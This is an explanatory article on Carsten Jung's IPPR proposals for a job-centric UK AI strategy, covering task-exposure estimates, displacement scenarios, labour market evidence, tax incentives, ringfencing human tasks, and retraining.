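# Carsten Jung's proposals for steering AI toward augmenting work in the UK

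## The case for a job-centric AI strategy

Carsten Jung is an economist who leads work on economic policy and artificial intelligence at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank. According to IPPR's profile page, *Carsten Jung*, he previously spent six years at the Bank of England, where he worked on the regulation of AI in finance among other subjects, and also worked on fiscal policy at the International Monetary Fund. Since 2023 he and several colleagues have published proposals for how the UK government should influence AI's effects on work. They mostly concern generative AI, software that produces text, computer code and similar material on request.

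The argument distinguishes between augmentation, where AI helps the same workers produce more or better output, and displacement, where it is used to produce the same output with fewer workers. In *Transformed by AI*, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan (2024) argue that the balance between the two depends on how developers design AI systems, how employers adopt them and what governments reward. They cite examples of both from 2023. Management consultants who used OpenAI's GPT-4 in one trial completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster, while an American eating disorders charity replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot.

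### Measuring which tasks AI could speed up

To estimate how much work AI could affect, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan matched O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation, to the UK's Labour Force Survey, which gave them about 22,000 tasks. They asked GPT-4 whether a person could do each task at least 50 per cent faster with GPT-4 or a similar model. An occupation's exposure is the weighted share of yes answers for its tasks. High exposure therefore does not mean that AI could do the job alone. They note that the figures would have been significantly lower if they had counted only tasks that AI could take over completely.

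They assessed how exposed tasks were to two kinds of AI. "Here-and-now AI" is generative AI as it existed at the time, used with little change to how an organisation works. "Integrated AI" is connected to an organisation's data and systems and can carry out tasks in them, such as placing orders or making bookings. They estimated that 11 per cent of tasks, weighted by hours worked, were exposed to here-and-now AI and 59 per cent to integrated AI.

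The increase came mainly from office work. Exposure rose from 19 to 70 per cent for repetitive cognitive tasks and from 8 to 72 per cent for non-repetitive ones, but only from zero to 10 per cent for manual tasks. Secretaries and personal assistants ranked highest for here-and-now exposure, at 69 per cent of their tasks. Jobs requiring less experience were, on average, 16 percentage points more exposed than those one level up.

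Jung and Srinivasa Desikan checked GPT-4's judgements of AI's usefulness by scoring a sample of tasks themselves. They agreed with GPT-4 in 87 per cent of cases for here-and-now AI and 76 per cent for integrated AI. The lower score is arguably the better result, because less of that agreement could be due to chance. If only 11 per cent of the sampled tasks deserved a yes for here-and-now AI, two judges answering yes at random at that rate would agree about 80 per cent of the time. For integrated AI, where yes and no are closer to even, chance agreement would be about 52 per cent. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also report a correlation of 0.8 on a sample of 250 tasks, with most disagreements in borderline work such as research and monitoring.

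For integrated AI, the authors instructed GPT-4 to answer no whenever a task involved exercising authority, required much empathy, carried high stakes or would first need significant reorganisation. They did this because they think AI will enter such work only if social norms and regulations change. The relatively low exposure of teaching or social work therefore deserves caution, since it only partly reflects what AI can do and is partly a result of this instruction.

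### What the scenarios assume

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan used the exposure scores to build three scenarios for each kind of AI. All the scenarios assume that employers use AI wherever they can.

| Scenario | Here-and-now AI: jobs lost | Here-and-now AI: extra yearly output | Integrated AI: jobs lost | Integrated AI: extra yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | None | £92bn | None | £305bn |
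| Central (a mix) | 545,000 | £64bn | 4.4 million | £144bn |
| Displacement only | 1.5 million | None | 7.9 million | None |

The £305bn in the top row is about 13 per cent of GDP, and the £144bn in the central scenario about 6 per cent.

A simplified example shows where such numbers come from. Ten workers each produce one unit of output, and 60 per cent of their tasks are exposed. Under the paper's assumption that exposed tasks go exactly 50 per cent faster and nothing else changes, each worker's output rises by 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. If all ten stay, they produce 13 units. If the employer wants only the original 10 units, it needs 10 ÷ 1.3 workers, or about 7.7, so between two and three jobs are lost. The same calculation with average exposure of 59 per cent and a labour force of about 33 million gives roughly 7.5 million lost jobs. The paper's own figure, calculated occupation by occupation,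 is 7.9 million.

Even 30 per cent is somewhat generous, because it rests on the assumption that each task adds value on its own. If a secretary's extra letters add value only when the meetings they arrange also take place, faster typing helps less. Time spent on the exposed tasks falls from 60 to 40 per cent of the original working day, so the whole job takes four-fifths as long and output per worker rises by 25 per cent.

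The central scenario assumes that jobs with more than 40 per cent exposure are displaced and jobs with less are augmented. The team of ten in the example would therefore lose two or three workers, while a team with 30 per cent exposure would keep everyone and produce 11.5 units. Employers do not follow such a rule, and a different threshold would change the total of 4.4 million.

The zero in the bottom row is also an assumption. Output does not grow because Jung and Srinivasa Desikan hold demand fixed and assume that displaced workers find no new work. If the two or three people in the example took any other productive job, the economy would produce more than it did before. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan describe the displacement scenario as extreme and all the scenarios as tools for thinking, "not predictions".

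Whether a real firm ends up with 13 units or 7.7 workers depends largely on whether customers want the extra three units. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained why in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. When AI halves the labour that a product needs, competition pushes its price down. The industry then needs more workers than before if sales more than double, as happened when assembly lines made cars affordable, but fewer if sales barely change. Economists call how strongly sales respond to price the elasticity of demand, and Klein Teeselink thinks they know little about which occupations have a high one. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that there may be a limit to how much copywriting anyone needs.

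This weakens the step from the scenarios to policy. The difference between no lost jobs and 7.9 million in the calculation depends on an assumption about demand, and there is no estimate of how far any tax, subsidy or rule would shift that demand. IPPR nevertheless warned in its press release *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024) that the worst case was "a real possibility" if companies were left to their own devices. The scenarios cannot show how likely any outcome is. They do support a more modest claim that is still useful to a government, and that Jung summarised in the same release as "technology isn't destiny". The same technical capability is compatible with very different results for workers, and employers' decisions account for some of the difference.

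### A slower path with new jobs at the end

Eight months later, the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, published its own estimates in *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024). The researchers began in much the same way, using GPT-4 to assess nearly 20,000 O*NET tasks. They concluded that full adoption could save almost a quarter of private-sector working time, equivalent to the annual output of 6 million workers. They also included a timetable and a way for displaced workers to return to work, both of which Jung and Srinivasa Desikan had left out.

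In the scenario the institute considers most likely, it takes until 2050 for 90 per cent of firms to use AI effectively. Firms turn a quarter of the time they save into job cuts and use the rest to expand or develop new products, so nearly 1.5 million workers lose their jobs. The losses peak at close to 100,000 a year around 2040, compared with an average of 450,000 redundancies a year in the UK over the preceding decade. New kinds of work follow about five years later, so unemployment peaks in 2040 at 340,000 above its normal level and returns to normal over the next five years. By mid-century, GDP is 11 per cent higher.

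In the institute's most disruptive scenario, 3 million workers are displaced and wait ten years for new work, with 1.5 million extra people unemployed around 2040. The institute does not think this particularly likely, yet it estimates that the lag in past waves of technology was also ten years. It shortened the lag to five years in its preferred scenario because it expects new technologies to spread faster now. The institute's model assumes recovery, much as IPPR's displacement scenario assumes permanent job loss, so neither result is evidence of which is more realistic.

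Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argue that history offers limited reassurance, because earlier transitions often took several decades, so children entered different trades from their parents and few adults had to retrain. Some transitions also went badly. When textile work was mechanised from the late 18th century, production moved out of homes and into factories that were less open to women, and women's share of employment did not regain its earlier peak until the 1980s. An economy can recover overall while many of the people who lost their jobs never do, and total unemployment figures would not show this.

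### What has happened to UK jobs so far

Klein Teeselink's study of millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 comes closest to supporting Jung's concern. Vickers reports its main results in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, firms with workforces highly exposed to AI reduced employment by 4.5 per cent on average. Junior posts fell by 5.8 per cent and accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The same firms became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies.

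Klein Teeselink compared firms with high and low exposure to AI before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that the two groups had followed similar trends until then. The concentration among junior staff fits Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's finding that less experienced workers are more exposed. It does not establish whether firms are replacing anyone with AI. Klein Teeselink told Singh that employers may be holding back from hiring because they do not know whether they will need people in a few years.

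Data on job adverts point in a similar direction. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) puts postings in mid-2025 at 5.5 per cent below the level implied by earlier hiring patterns. In *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Egan (2026) found that new adverts for the most exposed roles had fallen by almost 40 per cent since mid-2022, more than double the fall for the least exposed. In *Canaries in the column?*, published on the same blog in August, Schlicht (2026) used a different measure and period and found smaller declines of 15 per cent in highly exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed, with customer service down 23 per cent. Schlicht still called it "premature" to attribute the declines confidently to AI, because firms had hired too many people after the pandemic, labour costs had risen, and the occupations most exposed to AI are largely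 those that moved to remote working.

Other findings from 2026 show the opposite. Pedro Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* measured employment instead of job adverts. It found that since ChatGPT's release, employment had grown by 5 to 10 per cent in the UK occupations most exposed to generative AI and fallen by 2 to 4 per cent in the least exposed, mostly in building, warehousing and other physical work. A Bloomberg Economics analysis, reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026), found that vacancies in exposed roles were falling before ChatGPT existed and had risen since the summer of 2024.

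The findings differ partly because they measure different things. Employers can cut job adverts for years without total employment falling, if existing staff stay in their jobs. The disagreement about the period before ChatGPT is harder to resolve. Klein Teeselink finds that exposed and unexposed groups were following the same trend, Bloomberg Economics finds that vacancies in exposed jobs were already declining, and Serôdio finds that exposed occupations were already growing faster than others. Any estimate of AI's effect is measured against one of these baselines, so the choice of data can determine the result. Because the faster growth began before ChatGPT, Serôdio does not attribute it to AI. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledged in January that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter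 most for policy, and a new AI and Future of Work Unit is to look for better answers.

Large productivity gains are missing as well. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, cites the Bank of England's November survey, in which firms estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5 per cent over three years. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's augmentation scenario included a gain of 4 per cent of GDP from here-and-now AI alone. The UK has so far had neither the boom nor the collapse, which is roughly what we would expect if most firms were still in the early phases of adoption that Jung and Srinivasa Desikan described.

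Jung told Vickers in late 2025 that the timeline for the later phases was "maybe a bit more near-term than I'd thought at the time". He said the big development since the report was AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little supervision, because they make it easier to fit AI into software that wasn't designed for it. Progress since then has been fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. These are mostly software tasks, and an agent that can rewrite a program may still be of little use in an office with poor records.

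Jung added that the occupations he had identified as exposed were "probably still the right ones", but that is less certain. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing* describes an index by Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei of the jobs that AI could learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and feedback. Much of AI's expected progress comes from this method, and the researchers think it may affect a very different part of the workforce from the writers and analysts whom earlier studies identified as exposed. A government that protected only the occupations on the 2024 list could therefore protect the wrong people.

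### Three pillars and nine policies

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan respond to the uncertainty by proposing what they call a job-centric industrial strategy, a coordinated set of policies to protect jobs, create new ones and share the gains from AI. Industrial strategy ordinarily means government action to shape which sectors and technologies grow. They model theirs on climate policy, where states already use subsidies, taxes and regulation to favour some technologies over others. They consider the usual remedies of retraining and shorter working hours too narrow on their own. They also suggest a new central institution, because nine policies run by separate departments could easily work against each other.

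The strategy has three pillars. The first protects existing jobs and secures gains for workers, through tax incentives for augmentation and through ringfencing, which reserves a degree of human involvement in chosen tasks. The second creates new work and helps people move into it, through measures such as retraining and green jobs. The third deals with the consequences if the economy needs less labour anyway. The strategy includes a rough timescale for each policy to take effect.

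| Pillar | Policy | What it involves | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect jobs and secure gains for workers | Actions to augment jobs | Incentives so that productivity gains benefit employment | Medium term |
| | Ringfencing | For example, preventing the redesign of work in order to cut jobs | Medium term |
| | Changed fiscal incentives | Ending tax advantages for automation; possible augmentation subsidies | Short term |
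| Create new tasks and jobs, and support moves into them | Incentives for jobs with low exposure | Subsidies or tax relief for ringfenced and less exposed tasks | Medium term |
| | Retraining and upskilling | Guidance and support for major career changes | Long term |
| | Competition policy | Help for smaller firms to adopt AI | Medium term |
| Address lower demand for labour | Shorter working time | Fiscal incentives or stronger labour law | Short term |
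| | Taxes on the gains from automation | Specific AI taxes or wealth taxes | Medium term |
| | Social security reform, including universal basic income | A wider safety net for people who lose income | Medium term |

The report does not define these labels in years, and it leaves the detail of each policy to later work. The timings still support starting early. Only two of the nine policies act in the short term, and retraining, the remedy politicians turn to most readily, is the slowest. If agents have brought integrated AI closer, as Jung believes, a government that waits until the employment statistics are unambiguous will have little besides tax changes and shorter working hours that can take effect quickly.

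## Using tax, subsidies and reserved human tasks to favour augmentation

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan expect only two policies in the job-centric strategy to work in the short term, and changing fiscal incentives is one of them. They would first end tax advantages for automation. A government could then consider an augmentation subsidy, which is public money or tax relief for firms that use AI to raise workers' output instead of cutting jobs. Taxes on the gains from automation would come later, as an AI tax or a wealth tax. Two years later, in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), Jung and his IPPR colleague Roa Powell suggested stronger taxes on capital income, such as profits and dividends, for this last step.

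### Does UK tax favour software over workers?

Citing a 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Jung and Srinivasa Desikan write that tax policy in both the US and the UK encourages full automation over human labour. The best-known estimates, however, are for the US. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the effective tax on labour in the 2010s at 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate for equipment and software was about 10 per cent, and fell to about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

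In a rough comparison, a UK company can spend £30,000 a year on either a worker's salary or software. It can deduct either expense from its taxable profit, on which it pays corporation tax at 25 per cent. But on the salary it also pays national insurance, a payroll tax, at 15 per cent of the amount above £5,000.

| | Salary | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Employer national insurance | £3,750 | None |
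| Cost before corporation tax | £33,750 | £30,000 |
| Corporation tax saved | £8,438 | £7,500 |
| Final cost | £25,312 | £22,500 |

The worker costs 12.5 per cent more, entirely because of national insurance. Minimum pension contributions would add about £700, but they are deferred pay, not a tax.

Powell and Jung focus instead on the tax breaks for software that many countries have expanded. The main British one is full expensing, a capital allowance that lets companies deduct the whole price of qualifying equipment or software in the year they buy it. Without it, they would deduct the price of purchased software over several years, while still deducting wages at once. Full expensing therefore lets companies deduct software as quickly as wages. Abolishing it would penalise firms that buy software to help their staff as much as firms that buy it to replace them.

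The result also varies between employers. They pay no national insurance on most workers under 21, and an allowance of £10,500 a year means many small firms pay none on their first two or three salaries. Banks and insurers cannot reclaim much of the VAT on what they buy. A firm that could reclaim none would pay £6,000 of VAT on £30,000 of software, which is more than the national insurance on the worker. UK tax can therefore favour the worker over software in some of the offices most exposed to AI.

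The claim is broadly right for a typical company, but the bias is modest and has little to do with AI. Employers also avoid national insurance by using self-employed contractors. In its response to the November 2025 Budget, *Budget will ease cost of living pressures next year*, the Resolution Foundation think tank said the tax system's bias against payrolled work was at a record high.

Removing the tax bias would change few decisions about AI. National insurance changes an employer's choice only if software that could do the whole job costs between £30,000 and £33,750. If the software costs £5,000, replacing the worker saves money under any plausible payroll tax.

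It would also be expensive. Young (2026), in *CBI urges national insurance cut to create 41,000 youth jobs*, reports that the CBI, a business lobby group, wanted the threshold raised to £6,000. That would save an employer £150 on each worker above the threshold. Across the UK's roughly 30 million payrolled jobs, it would cost up to £4.5bn a year, or about £110,000 for each of the 41,000 jobs the CBI expected it to create. Most of the money would go to employers for jobs that already exist.

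### Telling augmentation from displacement

An augmentation subsidy is meant to avoid that waste by paying only firms that use AI to augment work. With AI, the earlier team of ten could make 13 units, or about 7.7 workers could make the original 10. Keeping the other 2.3 workers costs about £77,600, at £33,750 each. If the three extra units sell for £20,000 each, they bring in £60,000, so the employer loses about £17,600 by keeping everyone. A subsidy slightly larger than that loss would save the jobs.

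The tax authority does not know which firms are in this position. If only one in five claimants would otherwise have cut jobs, the government pays £88,000 to save 2.3 jobs, or about £38,000 per job, which is more than it costs to employ the worker. The subsidy is cheaper if customers want nearly all the extra output, but then fewer firms need it.

The software alone is a poor guide to which firms should qualify for support. In *If Taxpayers Fund Workplace AI, who will Train the Next Generation?* (Political Quarterly, 2026), Giray Gozgor describes a payroll team whose software takes over the routine checking. The firm can use the time saved to teach a recruit how to investigate errors, or it can decide that the remaining work needs only experienced people. The program and the invoice are the same in both cases, and a supplier would call its product an assistant if that earned customers a tax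 break.

Tax relief for research and development is a discouraging precedent because it also depends on how firms describe their spending. HMRC, the UK tax authority, estimated that error and fraud made up about a sixth of the relief's cost in 2020–21.

A government would instead have to look at what happens to the workforce. It could measure several things, but a firm could get round each of them.

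| Test | What the firm must maintain or provide | How it could pass while displacing workers |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Number of employees | Replace full-time posts with part-time ones |
| Payroll | Total pay | Dismiss junior staff and pay managers more |
| Hours | Total paid hours | Replace experienced staff with cheaper recruits |
| Entry-level hiring | Paid posts for beginners | Dismiss experienced staff or rename existing posts |

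The last two risks are already plausible. In his lecture *A modern Britain*, the Labour MP Darren Jones (2026) describes businesses considering laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience to make way for younger, cheaper workers who are better at using AI. A test based only on junior hiring would reward businesses that did this.

Payroll is probably the most practical measure for a tax relief. Employers already report each person's pay to HMRC, but report hours only in broad bands. Counting no more than, say, £50,000 per person would stop a firm from hiding redundancies behind executive pay rises. A firm that shrank because it lost a customer would still fail the test, and one that would have hired 20 more people without AI would pass. Payroll doesn't measure output either, so a firm that bought useless software and kept all its staff would qualify. A government would also need evidence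 of higher productivity, which is hard to get from a school or a law firm.

Gozgor's proposal is narrower and easier to enforce. Employers seeking a large public grant for workplace AI would have to explain how the technology will affect junior jobs and what beginners could still learn in them. They would also have to promise some paid posts for people without experience. Grants suit such conditions because officials can compare the plan with what happened and reclaim the money. The proposal builds on Alan Milburn's review of young people and work, which calls for firms with substantial state backing to say where their future staff will come from.

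The weakness is coverage, because a firm that pays for its own AI subscriptions would not have to give the government a plan. AI is also not the only reason employers hire fewer beginners. Gozgor notes that employers' training spending per employee was almost 30 per cent lower in real terms in 2024 than in 2011, and much of that period came before generative AI. Hiring commitments could be worthwhile for that reason alone, but a rise in junior posts would not show that a grant had prevented AI from displacing anyone.

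### Taxing AI, or taxing the profits from it

Vickers reports that the Labour MP Neil Duncan-Jordan has suggested businesses pay the equivalent of national insurance for each AI agent doing work that people used to do. Duncan-Jordan compares the charge to redundancy pay, except that it would also make up for the state's continuing loss of revenue. He says the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson replied that robots cannot pay national insurance because they are not employees. Duncan-Jordan called this "a bit dismissive".

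He has a point, since Parliament could create a new tax under another name. Deciding what to count is a more serious difficulty. Each employee has one salary, but a firm can run the same work through one AI agent or a thousand. The government could base the charge on the workers replaced, but then a company that replaced 100 clerks on £30,000 would pay £375,000 a year, while a new competitor that had never employed a clerk would pay nothing. A tax on all AI spending would treat the two companies equally, but it would also tax firms that use AI to augment their staff.

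Two economists whom Powell and Jung cite are wary of such taxes. In *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024), Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij of the International Monetary Fund argue that a special tax on AI could slow investment and hold back productivity, would be hard to put into practice, and could do more harm than good if governments targeted it badly. Powell and Jung cite the pair on both the incentive to automate and the case for taxing capital income. They also cite a 2026 paper by Acemoglu, David Autor and Johnson, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, in support of giving firms less incentive to automate.

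Taxing capital income avoids the need to define AI and works well with full expensing. Suppose a company spends £30,000 on software that brings in £40,000. With corporation tax at 25 per cent, the software costs £22,500 after the deduction and the company keeps £30,000 of the revenue, a gain of £7,500. At 40 per cent, it gains £6,000, so the software is still worth buying. The higher rate is therefore a way to share the proceeds of AI, but it gives the company no reason to prefer augmentation.

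The government could need this revenue. Jones cites estimates by the Windfall Trust that AI could affect between one and seven million UK workers, reduce tax on their work by up to £50bn and raise welfare spending by up to £20bn. But Jones warns that much of the wealth could go to American technology suppliers and be taxed abroad. Higher UK corporation tax would capture a British insurer's savings from AI more easily than the profits of the American company that sells it the system. Powell and Jung also want a sovereign AI fund to share the gains, because it is unclear which companies will profit.

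The government has shown little sign of adopting these tax proposals. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published in October, rejects broad-based tax rises. The main business measures reported in Ingham's *Healey extends energy VAT cut and raises bank surcharge in Budget* (2026) concern energy, fuel, bank profits and business rates. Lacey's *Budget 2026* (2026), an analysis for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, counts a record 98 policy announcements but almost no major ones. IPPR's one-line summary of Jung's pre-Budget paper, *Cost of living, economic growth and stability*, is about living standards and does not mention AI.

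According to HM Treasury, the National Living Wage will rise to £13.21 an hour in April 2027, adding £910 a year to a full-time worker's pay. The employer will also owe about £137 more in national insurance. This slightly increases the cost of workers relative to software. There are good reasons to raise low pay, but ministers who also want to discourage displacement may have to offset this effect. In *Budget 2026 speech*, Healey (2026) promised a 10-Year Plan and a Spending Review in 2027, which will give them further chances to do so.

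### Reserving tasks for people

Ringfencing keeps people involved in a task even where AI could do it more cheaply. People may still use AI for ringfenced tasks. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan want employers to decide where human involvement is desirable before they automate whatever they can. They suggest five kinds of task as examples.

| Kind of task | Examples | Reason for keeping people involved |
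|---|---|---|
| Relationships and trust | Mentoring, diplomacy, therapy | Empathy and social intelligence |
| Ethical and moral judgement | Social work, counselling | Understanding of emotions and culture |
| Creative expression | Novels, paintings, music | Originality, and keeping creative skills valued |
| High-stakes decisions | Diagnosis, court rulings, nuclear safety | Accountability and ethical consideration |
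| Complex problems in changing conditions | Business strategy, new research, emergency response | Flexibility and creativity |

Some of these reasons depend on what AI cannot do, so they may weaken as it improves. Others do not, such as a patient's possible preference for a human therapist however good the software is. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan also accept simply wanting to keep people in certain kinds of work as a sufficient reason.

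Under the proposals, businesses, unions, policymakers and possibly citizens' juries would agree on principles, and organisations would classify their own tasks, so ministers would not draw up the final list alone. The government would then support the tasks reserved for humans through tax incentives, regulation, digital infrastructure and skills funding. Workers' influence would depend partly on their legal rights to consultation.

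Each organisation would repeat a cycle of design, implementation and improvement. During design, it sets out why a task needs a person and arranges its work and software accordingly. This can include withholding data from AI providers so that expertise stays with the staff. During implementation, it publishes a description of how jobs and the wider organisation are changing, and a public body tracks such changes across the economy. During improvement, it checks whether the changes met their goals and whether the original reasons were right. For example, a hospital might require a person to tell patients their results, then find that patients prefer to read routine results online and want the doctor's time when the news is bad.

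The effect on total employment is harder to predict. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan rely on Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a household spends £50 on goods that AI makes cheaper and £50 on care. If the price of the goods halves and the household buys the same amount of everything, its bill falls to £75 and care rises from half of its spending to two-thirds. The £25 saved can pay for more care, and so for more carers. But this depends on care not becoming cheaper. If AI could safely have lowered the cost of a ringfenced service, customers, or taxpayers in the case of the NHS, pay more than they would have without the ringfence.

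Ringfencing may also save fewer jobs than the scenarios suggest. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan's instructions to GPT-4 left much of the work they would ringfence out of the job losses in their displacement scenario. Ringfencing would mainly protect that work in case norms and regulations change, and it would do little for secretaries or payroll clerks.

### Medical diagnosis as a test

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan say that AI can support diagnosis and treatment planning but that a person should make the final judgement. In 2024 they could cite accuracy as well as accountability as a reason, because AI was still worse than humans at recognising medical images, but the evidence on accuracy has since changed.

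*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women that compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

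This is a good result for augmentation, and radiologists remained part of the process. Earlier results from the trial had also shown a 44 per cent cut in their reading workload. A rule that a radiologist must be involved in every screening would therefore not guarantee how many radiologists are employed, because a hospital could still cut 100 hours of reading to 56. Whether it then employed fewer radiologists or gave them other patients would depend on how much other work was waiting.

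Microsoft's study is a harder case because its AI system worked without a doctor. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes the study, published in *Science*, in which the system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases after asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Simulated patients are easier than real ones, who forget symptoms or arrive with several illnesses, and a generalist would normally refer the hardest cases to a specialist. Even so, the gap is large enough to undermine the argument that a human should make the final decision because humans are more accurate.

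A human veto could make diagnosis worse under some conditions. Suppose a physician reviews the system's answers to 100 very hard cases, of which 83 are right, and overrules 20. If the physician cannot tell good answers from bad ones, about 17 of those 20 were correct. Even if the physician gets the other three right, the total falls from 83 correct diagnoses to 69. The veto helps only if the physician corrects more mistakes than they introduce, and comparing doctors' diagnoses with an AI's does not measure that skill.

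The argument from accountability holds despite these results. However accurate the system is, some patients will receive a wrong diagnosis, and they need someone who can explain the decision, reconsider it and answer for it. This doesn't necessarily require a doctor to make every diagnosis. The law could hold the hospital or the software supplier responsible, and a doctor who signs off hundreds of results without time to examine them is accountable in name only. A ringfence meant to ensure accountability would give a named clinician the time and authority to question a result, discuss it with the patient and order another test.

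## Creating less exposed jobs and helping workers move into them

Tax changes and ringfencing would at best reduce the number of people AI displaces, so the second pillar of the job-centric strategy is about finding work for those who are still displaced. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan do not think retraining can do this alone. Retraining can qualify people for vacancies, but it doesn't make employers need more workers.

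### Why similar jobs would fill up

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan matched the workers displaced in their central scenario to the most similar remaining jobs at roughly the same level of seniority. To measure similarity, they used software to compare written descriptions of the tasks in each job that AI could not automate. Common matches included about 140,000 administrative workers becoming managers in transport and distribution, and 120,000 customer service staff becoming sales and retail assistants.

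Some jobs would receive far more people than they could absorb. Elementary administrative jobs, such as mail sorting and messenger work, would gain new workers equal to more than 75 per cent of their existing workforce, and some hospitality jobs about 50 per cent. If demand for these services did not grow, 175 people would compete for the work of 100 in the administrative jobs. If they shared the hours equally, a 37.5-hour week would shrink to about 21 hours in those jobs and 25 in hospitality. At the same hourly rate, weekly pay would fall by 43 and 33 per cent respectively.

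The other possibility is lower hourly pay. But many of these jobs already pay close to the minimum wage, so employers could not legally cut pay by much, and more of the effect would probably be unemployment.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It holds demand for the receiving jobs fixed, even though the central scenario adds £144bn to yearly output and people would presumably spend some of that in bars and hotels. But a move between two jobs isn't feasible just because their task descriptions are similar. The receiving jobs include barristers and judges, who need years of training, and bed and breakfast owners, who need a property. The matching is more useful as a warning that a retraining programme could send too many people into the same jobs.

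Shorter hours make more sense in the offices that adopt AI. In the earlier example, AI lets ten workers make 13 units when customers want only ten. To make ten units, the employer can keep 7.7 workers full time or keep all ten on a 29-hour week at their old weekly pay. The second option saves nothing on wages, so Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest tax incentives or stronger labour law to encourage it. An employer could not afford the same deal in a mail room where AI has not raised output per hour.

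### Green jobs and social occupations

If existing jobs cannot absorb everyone, a government can try to increase demand for work that AI affects less. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan start with green jobs, which involve more manual and communicative tasks than other jobs. They cite an estimate that the UK could create up to 725,000 green jobs by 2030. That is more than the 545,000 jobs lost to here-and-now AI in the central scenario, but only about a sixth of the 4.4 million lost to integrated AI. It is also the top of a range, and the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, put the lower end at 135,000 in *A Net Zero Workforce* (2023).

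Jung and Srinivasa Desikan accept that many displaced office workers would lack the skills for this work. Low exposure to AI also does not guarantee demand for workers. Serôdio found that employment in the least exposed occupations, which include building work, had fallen since ChatGPT's release.

They therefore add what they call a thought experiment, in which the government adopts an industrial strategy for social occupations. These are jobs, such as social work, mental health nursing and sports coaching, in which at least 40 per cent of tasks, weighted by hours, are interpersonal or communicative. One aim is to increase the time that existing staff spend with people. A social worker might spend 15 hours a week with clients and ten on paperwork. If AI halved the paperwork, they could spend 20 hours with clients. This would improve the service without creating any jobs, and a council short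 of money might prefer to cut posts. The other aim is to employ more people in these occupations, which would require funding for their wages.

Baumol's cost disease makes that difficult, because care takes a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper. The economist William Baumol developed the idea from the performing arts, where a string quartet still needs four players but must raise their pay to keep up with other work. Similarly, if wages rise 2 per cent a year faster than prices and each carer can still look after only the same number of people, an hour of care costs about 22 per cent more in real terms after ten years.

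When a restaurant meal becomes relatively expensive, customers can pay for it with what they save on cheaper goods. Councils and the NHS buy much of Britain's care, but they receive none of that saving unless the government taxes it. Without more public money, visits will probably be shorter and posts left unfilled. According to Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, care and mental health services already ration time with clients and struggle to recruit because the work is badly paid.

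A full-time carer on next April's minimum wage of £13.21 an hour would cost about £28,900 a year, including national insurance. Hiring a million more carers would cost about £28.9bn a year, about a fifth of the extra output in the central scenario, although the government would recover some of it through tax and lower benefit payments. Hiring that many would still leave more than three-quarters of the 4.4 million without a job.

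Pay would also have to rise for the jobs to attract people. An office worker who moved from a £30,000 salary to full-time care work at the minimum wage would take a 14 per cent pay cut. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan want better recognition of skills and qualifications, and routes to promotion, which could make the move look less like a permanent step down. In 2025 the government set aside £500m for a first pay agreement in England's adult social care sector, due to take effect in 2028. Split equally among about 1.5 million workers, that is about £330 each.

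### What it costs a worker to change career

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest a National Employment Service, an idea from their IPPR colleagues, to tell people which career changes are realistic and how to train for them. This would help a 45-year-old payroll clerk on £30,000 who suspects the job will not last, though it would not pay the clerk's rent during a course.

"Currently, if you quit your job to retrain, you lose all your income," Jung told Vickers. People then live on their savings or, if they have none, on unemployment benefit, which in the UK is the third-lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Jung thinks this discourages people from changing jobs before their employer makes them redundant.

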